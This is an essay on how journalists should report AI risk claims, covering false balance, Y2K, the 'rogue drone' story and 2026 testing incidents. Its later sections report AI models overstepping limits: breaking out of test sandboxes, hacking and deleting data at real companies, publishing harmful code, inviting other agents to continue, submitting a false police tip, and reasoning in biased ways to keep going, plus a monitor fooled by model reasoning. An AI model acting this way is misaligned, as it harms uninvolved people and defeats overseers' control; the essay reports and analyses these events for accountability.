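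The obvious objection is that anyone could justify any warning, however weak the evidence, by imagining a bigger disaster. If the flood were replaced with a disaster that would cost a trillion units, a probability of one in 100 billion would give an expected saving of 10, which is still more than the response's cost of 5. Human extinction is about as large as a disaster can be. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

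One reply is that nobody can tell a chance of one in 100 billion from one in 100 trillion. At the second figure, the expected saving is 0.01 and the case for the warning fails. When the answer depends on a made-up number, the calculation adds nothing to the guess. Davila Montenegro offers a more usable condition, that a credible mechanism of severe harm can justify precaution before anyone has a precise probability. Buccino's best complaint is that many AI warnings describe no mechanism. When someone writes in a resignation letter that the world is in peril, but not from what or how, readers have nothing to assess.

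A response might also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. For instance, stopping one careful company could leave AI development to careless ones. If the only evidence for either effect is that somebody can imagine it, the tiny probabilities of preventing and causing the disaster cancel out. A society also can't afford to prevent every imaginable catastrophe, so it has to rank them, which again requires evidence.

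These replies defeat an argument that relies only on the size of the loss, but they are much weaker against people who think the probability is substantial. Many of those who warn of extinction put the chance at several per cent or more, and even a 1% chance would justify a response without astronomical numbers. The dispute with them is over whether the evidence, including surveys of experts, supports their estimate.

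The precautionary principle in environmental law avoids the mugging by taking costs into account. The version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, which Brysse and colleagues quote, applies only where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

### False balance

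False balance is giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion favours one of them. The standard example comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), a study of how American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. It uses Entman's definition of balance, under which reporters present the legitimate spokespeople on each side of a significant dispute and give the sides roughly equal attention.

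The researchers sampled 636 news stories from The Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, The Washington Post and The New York Times. Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity was warming the planet. In 53% of the 340, the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained all of it. Another 35% included both views but stressed the human contribution. About 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution, and about 6% presented only the case for it.

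The IPCC had concluded by then that humans were contributing, so Boykoff and Boykoff judged the even split a distortion. They thought the 35% of articles came closest to the science. Those articles still mentioned the dissenters, so reporters can include a minority view and avoid false balance, as long as they tell readers that it is a minority view.

In 1988 and 1989, most coverage stressed the human contribution to global warming. Even-handed coverage took over from 1990, as the subject became more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources.

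Boykoff and Boykoff also studied the newspapers' coverage of remedies and found that 78% of the relevant articles gave equal attention to cautious and urgent approaches. They counted this as bias too because, in their view, scientists agreed that governments should take immediate, compulsory measures.

The journalist John Fleck disputed parts of the study on his blog, Inkstain. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cites polls in which Americans strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, which makes it hard to argue that balanced articles had misled them. Boykoff and Boykoff had measured newspaper coverage but not what readers believed. In *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), Fleck accepted that they had found real problems in how journalists described the science, but said they had confused scientific findings with views about what ought to be done.

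Fleck's second objection is a good one. A climate scientist can estimate how much warming a ton of carbon dioxide causes, but whether the law should compel companies to emit less also depends on who pays and how much people value the future. Fair coverage gives space to people with different values, but it does not have to give equal space to a factual error made in support of one side, such as a claim that voluntary cuts are working when emissions are rising.

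### Balance when experts disagree

Boykoff and Boykoff could compare newspapers with a scientific consensus, but there is no such consensus about whether AI could cause extinction. According to Davila Montenegro, the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, describes important gaps in the evidence and wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. So a reporter doesn't create false balance merely by quoting a scientist who fears extinction alongside one who doesn't.

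Some experts, such as Yoshua Bengio, warn that AI could cause human extinction. Others, such as Emily Bender, stress harms that AI is already causing. A third group thinks both worries are overdone. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, argued in a June 2023 essay that AI would neither kill everyone nor ruin society. A broadcast debate with two guests leaves out at least one of these views. If the guests are Bengio and Andreessen, viewers may conclude that they must choose between fear of extinction and enthusiasm, and discrimination by algorithms drops out of the discussion.

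A debate with three guests would be better than one with two, but it would not solve the problem, because the camps are partly answering different questions. How likely AI is to escape human control is a factual question about the future. Whether an algorithm turned down qualified applicants because of their race is also a factual question, but it concerns past events, and a reporter who has verified the answer need not find somebody to deny it. Which danger governments should deal with first is partly a matter of values. A format that treats the camps as opponents makes it hard to see that somebody can fear extinction and also want action on discrimination.

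John Mecklin, who edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has argued that the press should cover existential dangers first, because without civilisation there would be no other issues to cover, Columbia Journalism Review reported. This argument works well for nuclear weapons, which plainly exist. Applying it to AI assumes that AI poses an existential danger, which is disputed. Mecklin himself told Columbia Journalism Review that scientists disagree about whether machine superintelligence will ever arrive. In practice, the Bulletin publishes contributors who contradict one another.

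Sharon Dunwoody, an American scholar of science journalism, proposed an alternative called weight-of-evidence reporting. Reporters find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lie, tell readers, and describe dissenting views as dissenting. They need not decide who is right. The proposal responds to an earlier observation by Dunwoody and a colleague, quoted by Boykoff and Boykoff, that balance often serves as "a surrogate for validity checks" because the reporter has neither the time nor the expertise to check the claims.

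A reporter covering climate change could follow the method by reading the IPCC's summary, but for AI the result depends on whom the reporter counts as an expert. People who build AI systems, people who study their effects on society and people who study catastrophic risk may give different answers, and none of these groups is obviously the right one to ask about extinction.

Expert opinion can also be wrong. In the 1980s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. Brysse and colleagues argue that the geologists resisted it partly because it was so dramatic. One palaeontologist wrote at the time that colleagues would prefer whatever explanation fitted the data with "minimum astonishment". A newspaper that allotted space by expert opinion in 1981 would have given very little to a theory that most scientists now accept.

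A reporter can describe the evidence precisely even when nobody knows which conclusion it supports. Davila Montenegro asks editors to state in the opening paragraphs whether an alarming claim comes from a laboratory result, an expert's forecast or a hypothetical scenario. A test in which a model resorts to blackmail inside a simulated company is evidence that a dangerous behaviour is possible. A forecast is evidence of what one expert believes. A scenario is an argument, and readers who know they are reading one can judge its steps.

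### The drone that "killed" its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, the drone lost points when its human operator told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* quotes the colonel's opening words, "We were training it in simulation".

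Nobody had trained such a drone. The society published an account of the talk, and the story spread across social media and into the news. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported that on 2 June an Air Force spokesperson described the scenario as "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. In a correction that Gizmodo Australia printed, the society said the thought experiment came from outside the military and drew on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes".

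The story changed as people retold it. Hamilton described a thought experiment as a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) examines a tweet that went further. The tweet's text said that the Air Force had trained a drone that "started attacking the human operators", and the word "simulation" appeared only in an attached screenshot. A reader could easily have thought that people had died.

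The story was alarmist because it presented an argument as an experimental result. A real simulation would have been evidence that a particular training method produces this behaviour, but the thought experiment shows only that a machine rewarded for hitting targets would have a reason to remove anyone who stopped it. For a simulated drone to act on that reason, a programmer would have had to make it possible to attack the operator and the tower, and the drone would have had to discover that attacking them increased its reward.

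Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, told DefenseScoop that systems trained on rewards often do surprising things, but usually by taking instructions literally or finding a loophole. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing, so it never lost. He doubted the drone story when he first read it because the machine in it understood its situation and turned on its controller.

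The reporters' mistake was more excusable than usual, because they were quoting the officer in charge of testing AI for the Air Force, and he had said "simulation". But if they had asked him which system it was, who had run the test and how often the drone had behaved this way, his first answer would have shown that the story was wrong. Fast Company Middle East's *POV*, by a technology journalist that same week, blames exhaustion and the pressure to publish quickly. Timing also contributed. The Center for AI Safety had published its extinction statement on 30 May, and Scharre thought that a year earlier the drone story would have interested only a few specialists.

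Some of the replies were too reassuring. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment should increase confidence that the department could develop and use AI safely. Imagining a failure is a sensible start, but it doesn't show that anyone has prevented it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, said the military's review process would have caught anything like this, but nobody had tested that claim either.

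Full Fact was more careful. It said it could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run, and concluded that there was no evidence the incident had happened as first described. It did not claim that such an incident could never happen, and Hamilton himself still called it "a plausible outcome".

### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1999 became 99. By the mid-1990s, people feared that many computers would read 00 as 1900 and fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs, and the date passed with very little trouble. People have argued ever since about whether the warning was false or the repairs worked.

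Warnings about the Year 2000 problem varied widely. Some people predicted the end of the world as they knew it and stored canned food. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a US Senate committee on the problem, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether it would be a bump in the road or cause a major worldwide recession. In March 1999 his committee called talk of the death of civilisation greatly exaggerated but the problem "very real", according to Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions*. The people storing food were alarmists, but Bennett's statements are much harder to fault because he said plainly how little he knew.

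In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the effort to prepare for Y2K, on which the United States had spent about $100 billion, had been necessary. It listed some failures, including delayed Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, but none had caused serious disruption. The committee also admitted it was surprised that countries that had done much less had so little trouble.

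The economist John Quiggin (2004) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that much of eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither suffered serious failures. He thinks most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them.

Comparing the countries that prepared with those that didn't is the right way to judge a warning that people heeded, but it only works if the two groups were otherwise alike. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with failures. The Senate committee added that latecomers had learned from the leaders and made many repairs in the last two months of 1999. These points explain the outcome in eastern Europe better than the outcome in Italy. A warning that AI will kill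 everyone allows no such comparison, because if governments acted on it and humanity survived, there would be no group that had ignored the warning to compare against.

Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in time. Gartner, a consultancy that sold advice on the problem, expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, because many accounting systems would reach the financial year 2000 early. The remaining failures would then be nearly twice as numerous as those in 1999. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But organisations probably repaired their critical systems first, which weakens this inference, because the survival of repaired systems is little evidence about unrepaired ones.

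Surveys before 2000 found that more than 70% of companies had already experienced Y2K faults, almost all of them unknown to the public. Some people thought this showed how widespread the bug was. The US government's Y2K council thought it also showed that companies could fix most faults without inconveniencing anyone. This is quite good evidence for Quiggin's advice to repair faults as they appeared.

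The cost-loss rule helps clarify the dispute, because its result changed as evidence came in. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. A warning that easily justified spending in 1998 could have been a poor reason to spend more a year later. On this evidence, the most likely conclusion seems to be that the warning was right but much of the money was wasted. How much was wasted depends mainly on how early in 1999 a careful official should have noticed the change.

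Official reassurance after Y2K was not entirely reliable either. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the international centre collecting them, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Bennett said people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

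The press gave sceptics of the Y2K bug far less than equal time before the date change. Most Australian daily newspapers ran a regular column on the bug, with titles such as BugWatch, while Quiggin could name only one regular commentator besides himself who doubted the official account. Weight-of-evidence reporting would have done little to help the sceptics, since almost every recognised expert disagreed with them.

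## Lab safety failures: what makes a governance concern concrete

People still argue about the Y2K warnings because nobody can check what would have happened on 1 January 2000 without the repairs. A governance concern should be easier to settle, since it is about something an organisation has already done or failed to do. But many accusations against AI companies, such as "the labs are reckless", are too vague for any document to prove or disprove.

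An accusation becomes concrete when it has four parts: a named actor, an act or omission with a date, a standard that the actor fell short of, and evidence that other people can check. The accusation against the imaginary lab that released a model eleven days before finishing a promised test has all four. If the reporter didn't name the lab, every company could agree that the industry cuts corners. Without a date, the lab could reply that it had fixed the problem long ago. If the lab had made no promise and broken no rule, the reporter would not have described a failure. If the dates were secret, readers would have to take the reporter's word for them.

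The standard is usually the hardest part to supply. It can be a law, a promise or a practice that people in the field accept. Reporters like promises because the company chose the words. But a lab with no safety framework has none to break, so a reporter who looks only for broken promises will find more at the labs that make the most promises.

The actor in a governance concern has to be a person or an organisation. An AI model can do damage, but it has no legal duties and cannot answer questions in court. A report that "Claude hacked three companies" is therefore incomplete as a governance concern unless it identifies who was running Claude and what they should have done differently.

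A claim that passes this test may still be false or trivial. Passing only means that somebody else can find out.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's finding | An authority that could demand documents, and heard the company's reply, found a breach | Conduct that the law doesn't cover, and recent events, because investigations are slow |
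| Internal document | What people at the company wrote or agreed to on a certain date | Whether anyone acted on it, and what other documents contain |
| Outside evaluation | How a model behaved under stated conditions, or whether a company's account fits its data | Behaviour under other conditions, and anything the company withheld |
| Company disclosure | That the company admits an event happened | Whether the account is complete and the explanation correct |
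| Named testimony | What one identifiable person saw | Anything that person was not in a position to see |
| Anonymous testimony | That a reporter found somebody credible, and where to look next | Almost everything, until a document or second witness confirms it |

The order is only a starting point. A single leaked page may mislead more than a careful eyewitness, and an outside evaluator who saw only what the company selected may add little to the company's own account.

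Company disclosures need the most careful handling because they mix damaging admissions with favorable explanations. If a company admits that its product attacked a stranger's computers, that is strong evidence, because the company had good reason not to admit it. Its explanation that the cause was innocent is much weaker evidence, because the company would want to say so whether or not it was true.

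### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned.

Reporters have difficulty learning the terms of such an agreement, since most of the people who know them have signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI without signing, was one of the few who could speak freely. His testimony could show what the company had asked of him, but not how it had written its rules for everyone else.

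Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that the provision should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, with clauses that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. The documents established what OpenAI's rules were and made any ignorance of them harder for Altman to excuse, but his signature does not prove that he read or remembered every clause.

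The documents left OpenAI little to dispute. It told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, and released most former staff from that ban.

The standard was the weakest part of the case, because although many people thought it wrong to make staff choose between their earnings and their freedom to warn the public, no law had been written for AI workers in that position. In 2025 California passed one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. SB 53 does not protect conversations with journalists, so a reporter who wanted to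 repeat Piper's investigation would still need a source willing to take a risk.

### Models that entered real companies' systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

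The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into an invented network and retrieve secret information that the tester has hidden there. Anthropic had told Claude that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet. Claude's search for the secret led it to real companies.

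Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it in the hour or so before the library removed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped after concluding that its target was real.

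This is a fairly complete governance concern. The actors are Anthropic and Irregular, and the omission is their failure to isolate the tests. Anthropic itself supplied a standard when it wrote that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The evidence is thinner, because it depends on Anthropic's own disclosure. When the company told the affected organisations on 27 July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything, so the public might never have found out if it had kept quiet.

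### How Anthropic's account changed

On 9 September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which revised much of what it had written six weeks earlier.

| | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Damage by Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database | Also deleted records |
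| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Misaligned behaviour, in an environment that should have been isolated |
| The research model that stopped | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since it carried on in most reruns |

A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers did not intend and would not approve of. In July, Anthropic argued that Claude attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was the reasoning Claude wrote as it worked, in which it repeatedly called its surroundings simulated.

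Anthropic's researchers later tested that explanation. They restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited what it could see to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the events leading up to them. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

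The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which they called biased reasoning. They described its readiness to cause harm in pursuit of a task as recklessness. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A journalist who treats a model's written reasoning as proof of what it believed, whether to blame or excuse it, makes the same mistake. A new monitoring system that Anthropic tried out also made this mistake, missing the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

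Every change in the table made the case look worse for Anthropic. The admissions in the July report had held up, but several of its reassurances had not. This is only one company over six weeks, but the pattern is what we would expect if companies find it easier to describe an event accurately than to explain its causes.

Other reassurances still held. Anthropic found no sign in the four cases that Claude had concealed its actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for further cases and found none as severe. These are still a company's conclusions about its own product. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff. That investigation could provide stronger evidence.

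### Escaped, hacked, went rogue

Journalists had to choose a verb for what Claude had done, and their choices implied different culprits.

"Escaped" implies that a model got past something holding it in. The word fits OpenAI's disclosure that its models exploited an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated environment, but not Anthropic's four cases, in which the connection was already open. Straight Arrow's headline, *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, used the word for both companies' models, though the article said Anthropic's had "unintentionally hacked" several companies.

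A headline can accurately report that a model "escaped" and still leave out the important fact. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* concerns an earlier test in which a researcher had instructed the model to try to get out. The model escaped as instructed, but the surprising part was that it then posted details of its success on public websites without being asked.

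"Hacked", which PBS used for the three July incidents, is easier to defend because it means gaining unauthorised access to a computer, and Claude did that. The word suggests a hostile motive to some readers, but people also call it hacking when a security tester breaks into a system by mistake. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) use "breached" and "compromised", which describe the result with less suggestion of a motive.

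TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue and hacked three organizations", which implies that they abandoned their orders. Anthropic, however, found no sign that Claude had pursued any goal beyond the task it had been given. That is arguably more troubling than rebellion, because an instruction to complete a task was enough to produce the attack. The phrase "went rogue" obscures the possibility that a model could do harm by being too persistent, and it leaves out the people who gave the instructions.

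Calling the incident a "misconfiguration" explains why the test machines were connected to the internet, but not why Claude attacked the companies it found there. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

The word also obscures the responsibility of the people involved, since someone configured the environment and someone else failed to check it. Defense One's summary described the models as "inadvertently given access to the internet" without mentioning who gave it to them. Axios was more informative, attributing the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

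Android Authority concluded that people have to make sure a test environment is sealed, "and we humans make mistakes". That was a fair reading of what Anthropic had published in July, but it was out of date by September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still explained that the environment had accidentally given the model false information "and the model believed it". Yet the article was about the assessment in which Anthropic said it was no longer confident that the model had believed this.

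A reporter can avoid both errors with a slightly longer sentence: "During a test that Anthropic and a contractor had failed to isolate from the internet, a Claude model attacked a real company despite signs that the company was real." This wording names the organisations, describes what the model did and makes no claim about what the model wanted.

### A test with the internet switched on

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made public a case that did not involve a misconfiguration. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

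Digital Trends reported that AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) submitted harmful code to a real software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. The agent then posted a public summary of its progress that invited other automated systems to continue, and a separate agent later found the post and did so.

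Journalists need to state the limits of Anthropic's reassurances. The September assessment found that Claude did not work with other agents in the four cases it covered, which did not include the British case. A headline claiming "Claude never coordinates" would be falsely reassuring.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's statement that the actions affected real people is compatible with this, since someone who has to examine and refuse harmful code has been affected even if the code never runs.

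The software developer Willison pointed out that AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Given both decisions, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the models attacked real targets. This is a good criticism, and it extends the governance concern to AISI's conduct as well as the companies'. It doesn't excuse the models' behaviour, because models are trained to behave well so that they will do so even when other protections are missing. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests.

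Journalists reported similar cases at two other companies. In August, CNN described how a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems and called this the "first known breakout" by Google's AI. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real systems. The word "breakout" fits only if the model defeated a barrier rather than found an open connection, so a reporter should establish which happened before writing the headline.

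### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious behaviour. Anthropic sorted the incidents into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and declined to name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

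One of them, Anthropic, had already identified itself. In CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the police said that Anthropic had informed them on 7 October and planned to publish a report. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press article, gives the fullest account. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder, and Claude filled in the form as though it might have information about the case.

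After Anthropic contacted them, the police searched their records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and had not reached any investigator. So two organisations with different interests and separate records agree on what happened, which is much stronger evidence than a company disclosure alone.

Eighty-one days passed between the false tip and Anthropic's call to the police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. If that date is right, the company took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. The first delay suggests weak monitoring, while the second raises the question of how quickly a company should warn somebody it has affected. A reporter who writes only that Anthropic "waited months" merges the two delays and implies that the company knew all along.

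Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, put the police's anger in the headline. The department's statement in the Associated Press article was stern but measured. The department reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and said that they must prevent their systems from sending police false information.

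KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reported that the models had displayed "dangerous behavior, including targeting government websites". The Sacramento station labelled the item as AI-assisted, and four other stations carried the same story on their websites. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had sent Claude to pages chosen at random, whereas "targeting" suggests that Claude picked out the government. "Dangerous" is also a strong word for incidents that Anthropic considered significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins, although readers have only Anthropic's word for that where it didn't name the organisations involved.

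The news reports were more specific than the company's document about what happened. "Submitting a sensitive form" could describe many things, and few readers would have guessed that it covered a false lead in a murder case. Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The term is useful to researchers looking for a common cause, but people also use it as a compliment.

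### The understated risk report

In November 2026 METR concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated how much the company's research was accelerating. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months under its safety framework, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Outsiders use the reports to judge whether the company is keeping its commitments, so an understatement matters even if nobody has been harmed.

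The claim has a named actor, a dated document and a standard, but other people can check little of the evidence. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative from the published assessment of the acceleration, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but reporters have only METR's judgement to rely on and cannot repeat the analysis.

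"Understated" is a careful verb because it means only that the estimate was too low, whether from an honest mistake, caution about uncertain figures or a wish to look slower. A headline writer who replaced it with "hid" would need evidence about what Anthropic's staff knew in August, such as an internal document with a higher estimate.

### How much attention these stories receive

The available counts don't show whether reporters neglect failures like these in favor of predictions of extinction. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues has no usable figure for governance concerns, and its sample ends in 2024.

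Counting incidents would not solve the problem either. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), describes a laboratory study in which a model resorted to blackmail and cheating in simulations, and notes that no real-world harm occurred. If such entries increase, it may be because researchers are publishing more experiments.

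Public television, the defence press and consumer technology sites all covered the July break-ins, and both national news and local radio reported the false police tip. These stories may have spread because each involves a machine doing something alarming.

Stories without an identifiable victim probably get less attention. The Associated Press article on the police tip gave one sentence to another case in the same report, in which Claude had submitted forms to a government website that Anthropic did not name. The behaviour was similar, but reporters had no identifiable victim to call. METR's finding about the August report involves no victim at all, and a reporter would need several paragraphs to explain what a risk report is, whereas a warning that everyone may die concerns every reader and needs no such explanation.

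Governance stories also change after the first headlines. Anyone who read about the July break-ins but missed the September assessment would still think Claude had been innocently deceived. The assessment is long and technical, and it came out the same month as Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Reporters can follow up on these stories by looking at what companies do next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, set out the changes the company had made since July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) highlighted the most newsworthy change, a temporary stop to some training and some cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also set new requirements for outside firms that test unreleased models without safeguards. Reporters can check on each of these changes later, for example by finding out whether an outside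 firm has met the requirements.

### Does the record punish honesty?

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies and testers involved. A company that searches carefully for such incidents and publishes what it finds will therefore look worse than one that never searches. If disclosure brings bad publicity, executives may decide to search less thoroughly.

Disclosing incidents does carry penalties, because it exposes a company to questions it would not have had to answer if it had disclosed nothing. Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about the incidents, and after the company replied on 24 August he sent a second letter. In it he asked for the rules that determine when Anthropic tells its leaders, the affected parties and the government about an incident, and whether the company would guarantee that nothing similar would happen again.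 The request for the rules makes a governance concern concrete, but no honest company could give the guarantee.

Disclosure can also raise the opposite suspicion. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the announcement reflected real worry or was marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting that it had broken into more companies than OpenAI had.

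A report of safety failures is more concrete when it includes how hard each company looked for them. Anthropic's July review found six problem runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found that Mythos 5 had misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The difference is weak evidence of whether the models had improved or deteriorated, because AISI gave the models internet access in its tests, while most of the runs Anthropic reviewed probably had none. A company that reports no incidents after reviewing no runs does not deserve a more favorable headline than either of these findings. Reporters can ask it how many runs it reviewed and whether an outsider checked.

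They can also judge the failure and the disclosure separately. Anthropic deserves credit for telling three organisations about break-ins, at least two of which had gone unnoticed, and criticism for letting the break-ins happen. If the credit cancelled the criticism, it would mean less, because a company could excuse any failure by announcing it.

The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that publicity silences companies. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later, and Anthropic urged other labs to do the same. Meta and Google confirmed their own cases afterwards. In September OpenAI disclosed six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to the Associated Press. But this record leaves out any company that saw the headlines and decided to keep quiet.

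Compulsory reporting would reduce what companies gain by staying silent. California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But it defines those incidents narrowly, mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. A false tip in a spam folder would almost certainly not qualify, so the Philadelphia police would still have had to rely on Anthropic to tell them.

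## Extinction claims: what supports them and how to read a probability

A reporter who hears that AI may kill everyone has no spam folder to search and no police department to call. The event hasn't happened, so the people who predict it rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AI will come to far exceed human ability.
2. It will pursue aims that its makers did not intend.
3. The safeguards meant to stop or correct it will fail.
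4. Everyone will die as a result, and not just some people in a lesser disaster.

The argument depends on all four premises, and evidence for one usually does little to support the others. An editor who receives a story about "new evidence that AI could kill us all" can therefore ask which premise the evidence supports.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes the debate as layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people when they first hear the argument, the next contains the standard replies, and so on. Gowers admits that until recently all his objections came from the bottom layer. He now takes the risk more seriously but remains too unsure to recommend a position.

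### Will AI far exceed human ability?

This premise has the best evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters (the people with the best record of predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

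Todd also checked his own predictions. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems.

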